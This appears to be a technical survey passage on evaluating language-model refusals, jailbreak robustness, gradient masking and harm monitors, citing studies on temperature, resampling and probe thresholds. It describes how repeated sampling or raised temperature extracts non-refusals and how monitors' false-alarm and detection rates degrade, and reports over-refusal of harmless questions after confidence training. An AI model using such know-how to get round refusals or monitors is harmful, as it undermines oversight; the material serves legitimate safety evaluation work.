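The refusal log-odds use only the first token of the answer. The evaluator lists the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and adds up their probabilities. If R is the list,

P_R = Σ_{t ∈ R} p(t | request)

refusal log-odds = log(P_R / (1 − P_R))

A total probability of 0.90 gives log-odds of 2.20. Other evaluators compute the probability of one fixed refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The sampled refusal rate is the share of refusals among answers generated at a given temperature. Greedy refusal is whether the model refuses when it always picks the most probable token, as it does in practice at a temperature of 0. Only the sampled rate and the greedy result describe answers a user could receive.

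Even at the first token, the sign of the refusal log-odds may not match the greedy choice. Suppose one refusal token has a logit of 2, and three tokens that open a helpful answer have a logit of 1 each. Greedy decoding picks the refusal token. But at T = 1 the three helpful tokens have a higher combined probability, and the refusal log-odds are −0.10. The log-odds are 0.90 at T = 0.5 and −0.60 at T = 2, so changing the temperature can change their sign.

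The probability of a specific refusal message depends on how a model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always in the same words, and after fine-tuning still refuses 90% of the time but uses three wordings equally often, including the original. The probability of the original wording falls from 0.90 to 0.30, although users get as many refusals as before.

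| Change | Refusal log-odds | Probability of one fixed refusal | Sampled refusal rate | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature halved, with two possible answers and refusal ahead | Double | Rises | Rises | Still a refusal |
| Refusals spread over more wordings with the same first token | Same | Falls | Same | Still a refusal |
| Sympathetic opening added before each refusal | Fall | Falls | Same | Still a refusal |
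| Apology added before each helpful answer | Rise | About the same | Same | Same decision |

### Logit differences in steering research

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push it towards a behaviour such as refusing. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave models questions with two options, one of which showed the behaviour, and measured the model's propensity for it as

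m_LD = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

Here y₊ is the label of the option that shows the behaviour and y₋ is the other label. m_LD is the log-odds between these two tokens, so a temperature of T divides it by T. Tan and colleagues summarise a vector's effect as the slope of the average m_LD against the vector's strength. A model with logits twice as far apart would get twice the slope while choosing the same options at every strength.

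Tan and colleagues note that m_LD ranks individual cases in the same order as the probability of y₊, but averaging over cases can make the two measures rank vectors differently. Suppose one vector gives two harmful requests refusal margins of 8 and −1, and another gives both a margin of 2. The first vector has the higher average margin (3.5 compared with 2) but the lower average probability of refusal (0.63 compared with 0.88). With the first vector, the model refuses only one of the two requests under greedy decoding.

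Such uneven effects are common. On several of the 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, steering pushed almost half of the inputs away from the intended behaviour. Braun (2025) studied 36 such datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found that steering was more reliable where the training examples changed the activations in similar directions. Both studies measured a choice between two options, which is quite different from a written refusal.

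Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha used both kinds of measure in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026). To find which parts of a model carry the effect of a refusal vector, they compared the logits of two next tokens, the steered model's choice and the unsteered model's. They report the result as a fraction of the full steering effect, so a shared temperature cancels out. To test whether steering worked, they judged whole answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

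### When the opening words mislead

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, compared the openings of answers with the whole answers. They gave seven open models 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, starts a greedy answer and checks it against a list of known refusal openings. If the answer keeps matching, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise the system discards it and samples an answer at the temperature in use.

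Over all three benchmarks, checking openings against a list of refusal phrases missed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals but only 2.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's, although Howard and colleagues had added phrases to the list for each model. Comparing the two models by their openings would therefore underestimate Qwen's refusals much more than Llama's. Qwen's rate was this high even though its openings varied little in JailbreakBench, a benchmark with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, where 87 of its 91 greedy refusals of harmful requests began with "I'm sorry, but I". Most of the missed refusals in the study deflected the request, argued with it or declined in words that were not on the list, and only 4.3% began as if the model would comply.

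Sampling makes the wording more varied. On JailbreakBench requests that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding, 43% of its samples at T = 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those did not match any known refusal. In the main experiment, 93% of its answers at this temperature were still refusals. The probability of the usual refusal text therefore fell much further than the refusal rate.

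These figures describe the text of openings, not first-token probabilities. A token score needs the same kind of list, but it can't distinguish openings that share a first token. The token "I" can begin "I can't" or "I can", so an evaluator has to count both or neither.

One variant of the method did use probabilities. When the greedy token didn't fit a known refusal, the variant checked whether the tokens that did fit had a combined probability of at least 5%, and if so, it continued with one of them. With Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench, both versions preserved every greedy refusal. But at T = 2, the share of prompts that got the kind of answer the benchmark intends was 84.0% with the variant, compared with 89.4% without it. The variant refused more harmless requests, so a small probability of refusal tokens was a poor sign that the model would, or should, refuse.

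### One answer and ten answers

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a dangerous request and refuses with probability 0.90. The chance that ten independent samples are all refusals is 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of at least one non-refusal is 65%. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of refusal from 2.20 to 4.39 and raises its probability to about 0.988.

| Decoding | Probability of refusal | At least one non-refusal in ten answers |
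|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.988 | 12% |
| T = 1 | 0.900 | 65% |
| T = 2 | 0.750 | 94% |
| Greedy | 1 | 0% |

Fine-tuning that doubles all the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature. If a company runs the chatbot and fixes the temperature, the improvement from 65% to 12% is real, and confidence is a mediator, not a confound. If users can choose the temperature, they can set it to 2 and restore the original refusal probability of 0.90. The gain also disappears if the chatbot decodes greedily, since it would have refused even before the fine-tuning. A provider could keep refusals steady at any temperature with refusal-gated decoding, but this offers no protection once people run the model on their own computers.

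Sharpening a model's probabilities makes refusal more likely only when refusal is already more likely than compliance. Suppose a model refuses one dangerous request with a probability of 0.90 and another with a probability of 0.30. Halving the temperature raises the first probability but lowers the second to 0.16, so the average refusal rate falls from 0.60 to 0.57.

The 65% figure also assumes that every request has the same refusal probability. A model could average 0.90 by always refusing nine requests out of ten and never refusing the tenth. Ten samples per request would then produce a non-refusal on 10% of requests, the same as with one sample. An evaluator therefore can't infer from an average refusal rate what happens when users ask again.

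Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p. If p is 0.8 and the system applies the temperature first, the model in the example always refuses at T = 1, because the refusal has a probability above 0.8. At T = 2 it refuses only 75% of the time. A small shift in confidence across the cut-off can therefore remove all non-refusals or restore them.

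### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Larsen's repeated tests, mentioned earlier, show how much refusals vary in practice. The four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful requests with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. A request counted as a flip if its five labels at one temperature were not all the same. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

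A flip rate measures consistency, so a model that always complied would have a flip rate of zero. Over all 20 answers per request, Gemma 3 12B flipped on the fewest requests (18.4%) but also had the lowest refusal rate (78.5%). Qwen3 8B flipped on the most requests (27.7%) and had the highest refusal rate (92.5%).

Many flips are also mild, between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with a flip among the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

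Inconsistent judging also inflates the rate. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels on nine of those requests. If the same error rate held for all 876 requests, inconsistent judging would account for about 51 of this model's 81 flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge was inconsistent on only one of 643 such requests. The rate's rise with temperature is therefore better evidence about the models than the 7.8% at temperature 0, although varied answers may also be harder to judge.

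The compliance rate did not rise with the number of flips, and was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers at this temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. Another possible reason is that sampling turns some answers that comply under greedy decoding into refusals, as well as the reverse.

Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures and looked only at requests that each model refuses greedily. At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals. The share of requests with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples varied widely between models:

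| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

These results depend on how the system discards unlikely tokens, so temperature alone does not fully describe the test. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B a different cut-off rule because, with its default settings, it produced degenerate text in 99.97% of pilot answers at T = 2.

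The failures also seem to cluster on particular requests. For Gemma 4 E4B, about 87% of single answers at T = 2 were still refusals. If every request had the same risk, about 75% of them would produce at least one non-refusal in ten samples, twice the share observed. Part of the gap arises because incoherent answers lower the refusal rate but don't count as non-refusals. The rest suggests that the model's answers vary between refusal and non-refusal on some requests but hardly ever on others. Larsen found a similar pattern by topic. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% drew inconsistent answers, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

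Some of the lost refusals were probably mistakes. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 104 JailbreakBench requests. Only 91 of these were harmful, so it should have answered the other 13 or so. Refusal-gated decoding preserves these mistaken refusals too.

### A hundred answers to the same request

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2 7B the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, in their original wording and at a temperature of 0.8. They counted a request as a success for the user if at least one of the 100 answers passed a judge. The result depended heavily on the judge:

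| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Absence of listed refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model with written criteria for specific, convincing help | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | About 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automatic judges had given 0%. Repeating the requests therefore exposed behaviour that single answers had not. But some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent, so the 100% figure is weak evidence that the model gave dangerous help.

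Repetition also gives a judge more chances to be wrong. If a model always refuses and the judge mistakes 1% of refusals for successes, 63% of requests will have at least one false success in 100 answers. The informal reading suggests that judging errors don't explain everything, though it relied on one person's criteria and one small, old model. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes harmful answers improbable without ruling them out. They don't treat this as established, because incoherent text that passes the judge could also explain some of the successes.

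### Training that rewards low entropy

If confident refusals are safer, one could train a model to be more confident. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, did this by rewarding low entropy. The entropy of a next-token distribution is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. For an answer of n tokens, the reward is

r = −(1/n) · Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) · log p_t(v)

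Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The idea came from a difference between safe and harmful answers. When Llama 3.1 8B answered harmful requests in disguised forms, its safe answers had an average entropy of 0.48 and its harmful ones 1.16. The team then sampled several answers to each of thousands of unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset and used reinforcement learning to favour the most confident ones. The defence success rate is the share of harmful prompts, over 20 kinds of disguise, on which the model did not give harmful help:

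| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Low entropy | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Low perplexity, another measure of confidence | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| High entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |

The random reward had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come from further training alone. The opposite reward made the models less safe. These controls are good evidence that rewarding confidence caused the improvement.

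They don't show what the model learned. It may refuse the same requests more consistently, or refuse requests it used to answer. Varying the decoding temperature would help separate the two, but none of the controls does this. As the temperature of the original model approaches zero, its refusal rate approaches its greedy refusal rate. If the original model already refused 99% of these prompts greedily, the training achieved roughly what a lower temperature would have. If it refused only 85%, the training changed which requests the model refuses.

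The reward also doesn't depend on whether a request is harmful. A standard refusal has low entropy whatever the question, so the method could teach a model to refuse too much. Shen and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps because models trained for longer occasionally refused harmless questions. When they loosened the penalty for moving away from the original model, the defence rate rose to 99.7%, but the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 5.6 points, a drop they attribute to overfitting to refusal patterns.

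At the chosen settings, scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning mostly held steady or improved, so the models had not begun to refuse everything. But excessive refusal would show first on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. These benchmarks contain few such questions, and the study reports no refusal rate for them.

### Confidence in safety tokens

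Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for the tokens on which refusals depend. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with its chat version on harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose probability was highest in the chat version relative to the base model. The top ten include "cannot" and "assistant", but also "I", "can", "or" and a comma. They then changed the logits of these tokens in the base model at every step of its answers:

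| Change to 50 tokens | Unsafe answers, safety tokens | Unsafe answers, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to each logit | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The experiment changed the tokens' probabilities directly, so it is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. But the random tokens are a weak control, because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare and many would stay improbable even with 5 added to their logits. Fifty tokens as common as "I" and "can" would be a fairer comparison.

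The lack of harmless requests is the larger problem. Suppose the boost adds 5 to the log-odds of refusing any request. The refusal probability rises from 0.50 to 0.99 for a harmful request with log-odds of 0, and from 0.02 to 0.73 for a harmless one with log-odds of −4. Unsafe answers nearly disappear, but the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues also followed the chat model while they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. The probability of the safety tokens and the share of safe answers fell together. Their remedy, PACT, penalizes the model during fine-tuning when its probabilities for these tokens move away from those of the original chat model. After ordinary fine-tuning on news classification with 10% harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 95.0% of requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.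 With PACT the figure was 13.5%, compared with 7.0% before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning without harmful examples raised the rate only to 8.0%.

In PACT, restricting the penalty to safety tokens and weighting them by importance reduced unsafe answers from 73.0% to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from mixing in probabilities that the original model computes without seeing the request. Those probabilities can't depend on whether the request is harmful, so they may encourage refusals in general. Accuracy on news classification stayed near 89%, which shows that the model still did the task it was trained on. All the safety tests used harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the model refused harmless requests outside that task.

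### Separating confident refusals from well-placed ones

An evaluator can distinguish these possibilities by testing harmful and harmless requests on similar topics before and after training. If refusing and helping are the only two outcomes, each kind of change leaves a different pattern:

| What training changed | Greedy refusals of harmful requests | Greedy refusals of harmless requests | AUROC of the refusal log-odds |
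|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only, with all log-odds multiplied by the same number | Same | Same | Same |
| Readiness to refuse, with the same amount added to all log-odds | Rise | Rise | Same |
| Placement of refusals | Rise or stay the same | Fall or stay the same | Rises |

The AUROC here measures how well the refusal log-odds rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Answers can open in many ways, so the log-odds should be checked against judged answers. The sampled refusal rates should come from the temperature and cut-off rule that users will get. For the entropy-trained models and for PACT, this would mean running the existing models on a set such as XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and is one of the benchmarks that Howard and colleagues used.

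## Apparent robustness produced by extreme confidence

A classifier that labels ordinary messages correctly may still fail when someone changes a few words to fool it. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Nobody can try every change, so evaluators run an automated search for one that flips the label, and count the classifier as robust on that text if the search finds none. The score therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as the model.

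The film-review experiment by Raina and colleagues shows most clearly that confidence alone can falsely raise a safety score. The experiment is now dated, since its main classifier, DeBERTa, has only about 110 million parameters and sorts texts into fixed classes.

### Why the search loses its signal

The search uses the model's probabilities to rank words by importance. Suppose changing one word lowers a two-class margin from 4 to 3, and changing another lowers it only to 3.9. At T = 1, the probability of the correct label falls by 0.029 for the first word and 0.002 for the second, so the search ranks the first word higher. At T = 0.1, the drops are about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent such small differences from 1, so the computer records both drops as zero. The search then can't rank the two words, and it may miss a few changes that would have flipped the review's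 predicted label.

Raina and colleagues ranked the words of each review by their apparent importance, first using the original classifier and then an overconfident copy. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.28 for one standard test and 0.29 for another. With two classes and exact arithmetic, changing the temperature can't reorder single-word changes, so rounding is probably the main cause of the low correlation.

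Extreme underconfidence has a similar effect. In one version of the classifier, average confidence was 50.00007%. 32-bit arithmetic can represent only about a dozen distinct values between 50% and that average.

Apparent robustness produced by extreme confidence is a form of gradient masking, in which a model still has weaknesses but gives a search little useful information for finding them. The term comes from work on images, where a search often follows the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes with each pixel. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masking of some kind.

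Defensive distillation trained a network at a high temperature T and then used it at temperature 1, which made its logits too large by a factor of T. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) found the resulting network no more secure than an ordinary one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the general problem, which is that multiplying all logits by a large number changes no decision but makes the gradient of the usual loss vanish on correctly classified inputs.

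### Scores before and after recalibration

Raina and colleagues removed the masking by running the search on a recalibrated copy, as described earlier, with a temperature fitted on labelled held-out reviews. These are the results for one standard test on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Average confidence | Accuracy under the test | After recalibration |
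|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.96% | 97.08% | 20.42% | 20.46% |
| Very low temperature | 88.96% | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| Very high temperature | 88.96% | 50.00% | 25.17% | 27.58% |
| Gradient normalisation in training | 88.56% | 99.96% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| DDi-AT, a published training method | 87.90% | 99.97% | 61.07% | 23.08% |

Recalibration removed almost all of the 38.9-point gain from the low temperature. DDi-AT kept 2.7 points of its 40.7-point advantage over the original, or about 7%.

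The high-temperature classifier's score rose after recalibration because the procedure had failed, leaving confidence at 50.00%. When Raina and colleagues instead looked for the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy under a test, the score fell to 20.86%. An evaluator who recalibrates a model should check that its confidence has changed before concluding that a gain is real.

The size of the illusion varied widely. On Rotten Tomatoes, the low temperature added 6 points under one of the four tests and 45 under another. On news articles, it raised accuracy from 42.25% to 88.21%, close to the 93.75% the classifier scored on unaltered articles. DDi-AT scored 88.96% there, but the paper reports no recalibrated score for news articles, so it's unknown how much of that robustness was real.

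### Overconfidence by accident

DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on altered examples so that it learns to withstand them. Its developers showed promising results on images in 2023. Its overconfidence arose from training, without anyone setting a low temperature. Raina and colleagues traced it to gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same size. Without normalisation, DDi-AT's average confidence fell from 99.97% to 96.98%. Updates normally shrink as a model gets its training examples right, so normalisation probably keeps pushing the logits apart long after the answers have stopped changing.

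Normalisation also raised the score of an older adversarial training method, PGD, from 26.70% to 64.45%. After recalibration, the normalised version scored 25.20%, slightly less than the version without normalisation.

The illusion can even mislead developers who are choosing between settings of one method. Raina and colleagues varied how many altered examples DDi-AT used per text and how many steps it took to find each one:

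| Altered examples | Steps | Accuracy under the test | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.59% | 28.08% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |
| 5 | 7 | 31.68% | 29.92% |

The setting that scored highest before recalibration scored lowest afterwards. The other four settings scored too close together to rank reliably, given the variation between training runs.

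Even ordinary training can cause gradient masking if the task is easy enough. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to tell filled bubbles on ballots from empty ones. Some networks gave a confidence of exactly 1. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the computer rounded the less likely class's probability to zero, which made the gradient zero too.

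One of these networks scored 100% at every limit on the size of changes, even when the test could set every pixel to any value. No useful classifier can be that robust, since unlimited changes can turn an empty bubble into a filled one. When Mahmood and colleagues based the test on logits instead of probabilities, accuracy fell to 50% at the second-largest limit and to zero at the largest. The network still scored 100% on both tests for the smallest changes, so masking had hidden only its weakness to larger, more visible ones. A version trained on a harder set of images scored between 17% and 65% on the probability-based test and zero at every limit on the logit-based one.

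### All four premises hold

The claim that confidence caused a spurious gain rests on the four premises set out earlier, and the low-temperature film-review classifier is a rare case where one can check all four directly. The score depends on confidence, because changing only the temperature raised it from 20% to 59%. The intervention raised confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% on unaltered reviews and from 86.04% to 99.95% on altered ones.

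Robustness doesn't depend on confidence here. A review is vulnerable if some permitted change flips its label, and changing the temperature never changes a label, so the same altered reviews fool both versions of the classifier. The shift in confidence is large enough to explain the higher score, since undoing the shift brought the score back to 20.45%.

The case against DDi-AT is slightly less direct because training changed the weights as well as the confidence. The recalibrated test provides separate evidence about robustness, and the remaining 2.7 points are not much more than the standard deviation between training runs (2.0).

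Robustness is easier to check than faithfulness because each altered review that flips the model's label proves a weakness. If two tests permit the same changes and one finds more failures, the lower accuracy is the better estimate of the model's robustness. There is no comparable proof that an explanation is unfaithful, which is one reason the pruning results remain ambiguous.

### Training at a high temperature

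Raina and colleagues also made a classifier more robust by using T = 200 in ordinary training, without showing it any of the altered reviews used in the tests. Its recalibrated accuracy rose from 21% to 31%. Before recalibration it scored 61.01%, so about a quarter of the apparent 40-point gain was real.

The paper's explanation is that a high training temperature flattens the probabilities, which forces the model to push its logits further apart to reduce its loss. The paper confirms that the logits spread out. But larger logits alone wouldn't help, because the effect of each changed word could grow by the same factor. The margin has to grow relative to those effects, and the paper leaves explaining why it does to future work.

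The benefit also depended on the data. On news articles, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered recalibrated accuracy from 43.0% to 37.6%. With about a tenth of the training data, the same change raised it from 42.1% to 49.2%. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The film-review results only partly support their description of high temperatures as complementary to adversarial training. Raising the temperature improved the PGD classifier from 25.20% to 31.46%. With the default number of training steps, however, none of the four adversarial training methods beat the 31.49% that ordinary training reached at the same temperature. One method reached 37.02% with half as many steps, but its results varied widely between training runs.

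*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) reports a much larger gain on images. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased a network's accuracy from 0% to 94% under a test that follows the gradient of the usual loss, but only from 19% to 37% under a test that compares logits.

Xuan and colleagues ran both tests at T = 1 and argue that this keeps the gradients intact. Earlier work on defensive distillation suggests the opposite, because training at T = 100 and testing at T = 1 tends to leave the logits far too large. Much of the 94% is therefore probably an illusion. Xuan and colleagues themselves say that the networks do not resist tests that target a particular wrong class. The smaller gain may be real, but they did not repeat the tests with recalibrated logits.

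### What a temperature check can miss

If accuracy under a test falls sharply when the evaluator rescales the logits by changing the temperature used in the search, the original score was too high. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used this method to expose masking in a published image defence. If the score stays the same, the model may still have weaknesses that the search can't find at any temperature. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed a defence that scored higher under a test with rescaled logits than under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of tests.

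*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, avoids having to choose a temperature. One of its measures divides one difference between logits by another, so a shared temperature cancels out.

Testing a model on altered texts found with another model is a weaker check, because different models have partly different weaknesses, so these texts miss many of the tested model's. When Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT on altered reviews found with the original classifier, its accuracy was still 50%, compared with 23% after recalibration.

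Researchers also look for warning signs that don't involve temperature. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), an attack should succeed more often when it can make larger changes to the input, and should always succeed when there is no limit on those changes. The ballot classifiers failed both checks. But passing such checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed that a defence could pass a standard list of five checks even though its apparent robustness came from masking.

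### Generative models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the film-review experiment on generative language models. Raina and colleagues named this as an open question, and there are reasons to expect a different result. Some tests of chatbots use only the written answers, so tiny differences in probability don't matter. Others track the log-probability of an unwanted answer, which can change noticeably even when the probability is minute. Extreme confidence should therefore interfere less with both kinds of test than with a search based on ordinary probabilities, but this prediction rests on arithmetic and no experiment has confirmed it.

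There is better evidence for other distortions in these tests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports results from one automated test on Llama 3.1 8B with small changes to the set-up, such as the chat template and numerical precision. The test's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Lower precision can affect confidence, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

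Errors by automated judges can make a model look less robust than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels and found that the judges overestimated how often adversarial attacks succeeded. Under conditions typical of adversarial testing, their verdicts were on average only slightly better than chance.

False gains in robustness may also go undetected for longer in language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that later researchers broke more than 50 published defences, mostly by designing tests for each one. According to the paper, such re-evaluations will probably be rarer for language models because testing them takes far more computing time.

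## Monitor scores when the threshold stays and the traffic changes

A monitor's error rates can change even when nobody is trying to fool it. Companies that run chatbots often use a second model, or a probe on the chatbot's activations, to score each request for signs of harm. They choose a threshold using prompts collected in advance, then apply it to whatever users send. If all the scores later rise, as in the earlier example of an updated detector, the detection rate goes up even though the monitor hasn't improved.

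### How developers set a threshold

Developers usually decide first how many false alarms they can accept. They score a set C of harmless prompts and, for a false-positive budget α, place the threshold at a quantile of those scores:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

Here s(x) is the score of prompt x. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, the threshold lies at about the tenth-highest score. The method needs no harmful examples, which are harder to collect, but it does not guarantee how many harmful requests the monitor will catch.

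The budget carries over to new traffic only if that traffic resembles C. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound for the favourable case where both come from the same distribution. With m prompts in C, the true false-positive rate exceeds the budget by at most √(log(2/δ) / 2m), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 200 prompts, 95% certainty and a budget of 5%, the true rate could be as high as 14.6%, an excess of 9.6 percentage points. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once. It doesn't apply to traffic from a different distribution, however many prompts C contains.

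### Adding a constant to every score

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of −1 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The threshold is 0. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

| Situation | FPR | TPR | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, half of requests harmful | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 84% |
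| 1.5 added to every score | 69% | 99% | 0.92 | 59% |
| 1.5 added to harmless scores only | 69% | 84% | 0.64 | 55% |
| Original scores, 1% of requests harmful | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 5% |

Adding 1.5 to every score raises detection from 84% to 99%, but moving the threshold to 1.5 restores the original rates. The shift matters to users because the monitor blocks more harmful requests. But the company could have achieved the same result at any time by lowering its threshold, so presenting the higher detection rate as better recognition of harm would be misleading.

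Strict thresholds are more fragile. In the original setting, a false-positive budget of 1% puts the threshold at 1.33, which catches 37% of harmful requests. After the shift, the same threshold flags 20% of harmless requests and 88% of harmful ones.

Even if the detector stays the same, scores for harmless requests can shift when users start sending unfamiliar kinds of them, while scores for harmful requests do not change. Moving the threshold can then restore the false-positive rate, but the detector will catch fewer harmful requests.

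### When harmful requests become rarer

A change in the share of harmful requests doesn't affect the FPR, TPR or AUROC, as long as the mix of requests within the harmful and harmless groups stays the same. Precision can still fall sharply. If 1% of requests are harmful, the example detector raises about 19 false alarms for every correct alarm.

Calibration changes too. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the two normal curves in the example give log-odds of harm of 2s for a score of s. A score of 1.5 therefore means a 95% probability of harm. If the harmful share is π, the log-odds become

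2s + log(π / (1 − π))

At a share of 1%, this subtracts 4.6, so the same score corresponds to a probability of 17%. A detector calibrated on a balanced test set would still output 95%.

### Updating the model under a fixed probe

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines a close real-world counterpart to the added constant. Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. They kept the probe, threshold and prompts fixed, which separates the effect of the update from any change in what users ask.

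Across 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the probe still worked as intended.

Shire and Kim tested such a check on a wider set of model layers. A rule based on changes in AUROC caught 1.9% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores caught 91.8% of them and correctly passed 89.8% of the other cases.

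The updates changed the spread of the scores as well as their mean, and both affected the false-positive rate. A simple model using both predicted the change in that rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the rate barely changed in most cases. In the 22 cases where it changed more, the model was that accurate 77.3% of the time.

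### From curated prompts to real users

The same kind of failure occurs when the model stays fixed and the prompts change. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. Four of the detectors read a model's internal signals, and the fifth, a simpler one, looks for improbable text. The tests covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and twelve families of jailbreaks.

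They first set each threshold to a 5% budget using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false positives on harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, taken from the ToxicChat dataset. For MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. A linear probe also exceeded its budget on all four models:

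| Chat model | False positives on real prompts | Detection, curated threshold | Detection, threshold reset on real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Both detection columns use the same probe and jailbreak prompts, so the difference comes entirely from the threshold. On Llama-2, the probe flagged 95.4% of the jailbreaks at a threshold that gave more than 5% false alarms among real users. At a threshold that gave roughly 5%, it flagged 70.5%.

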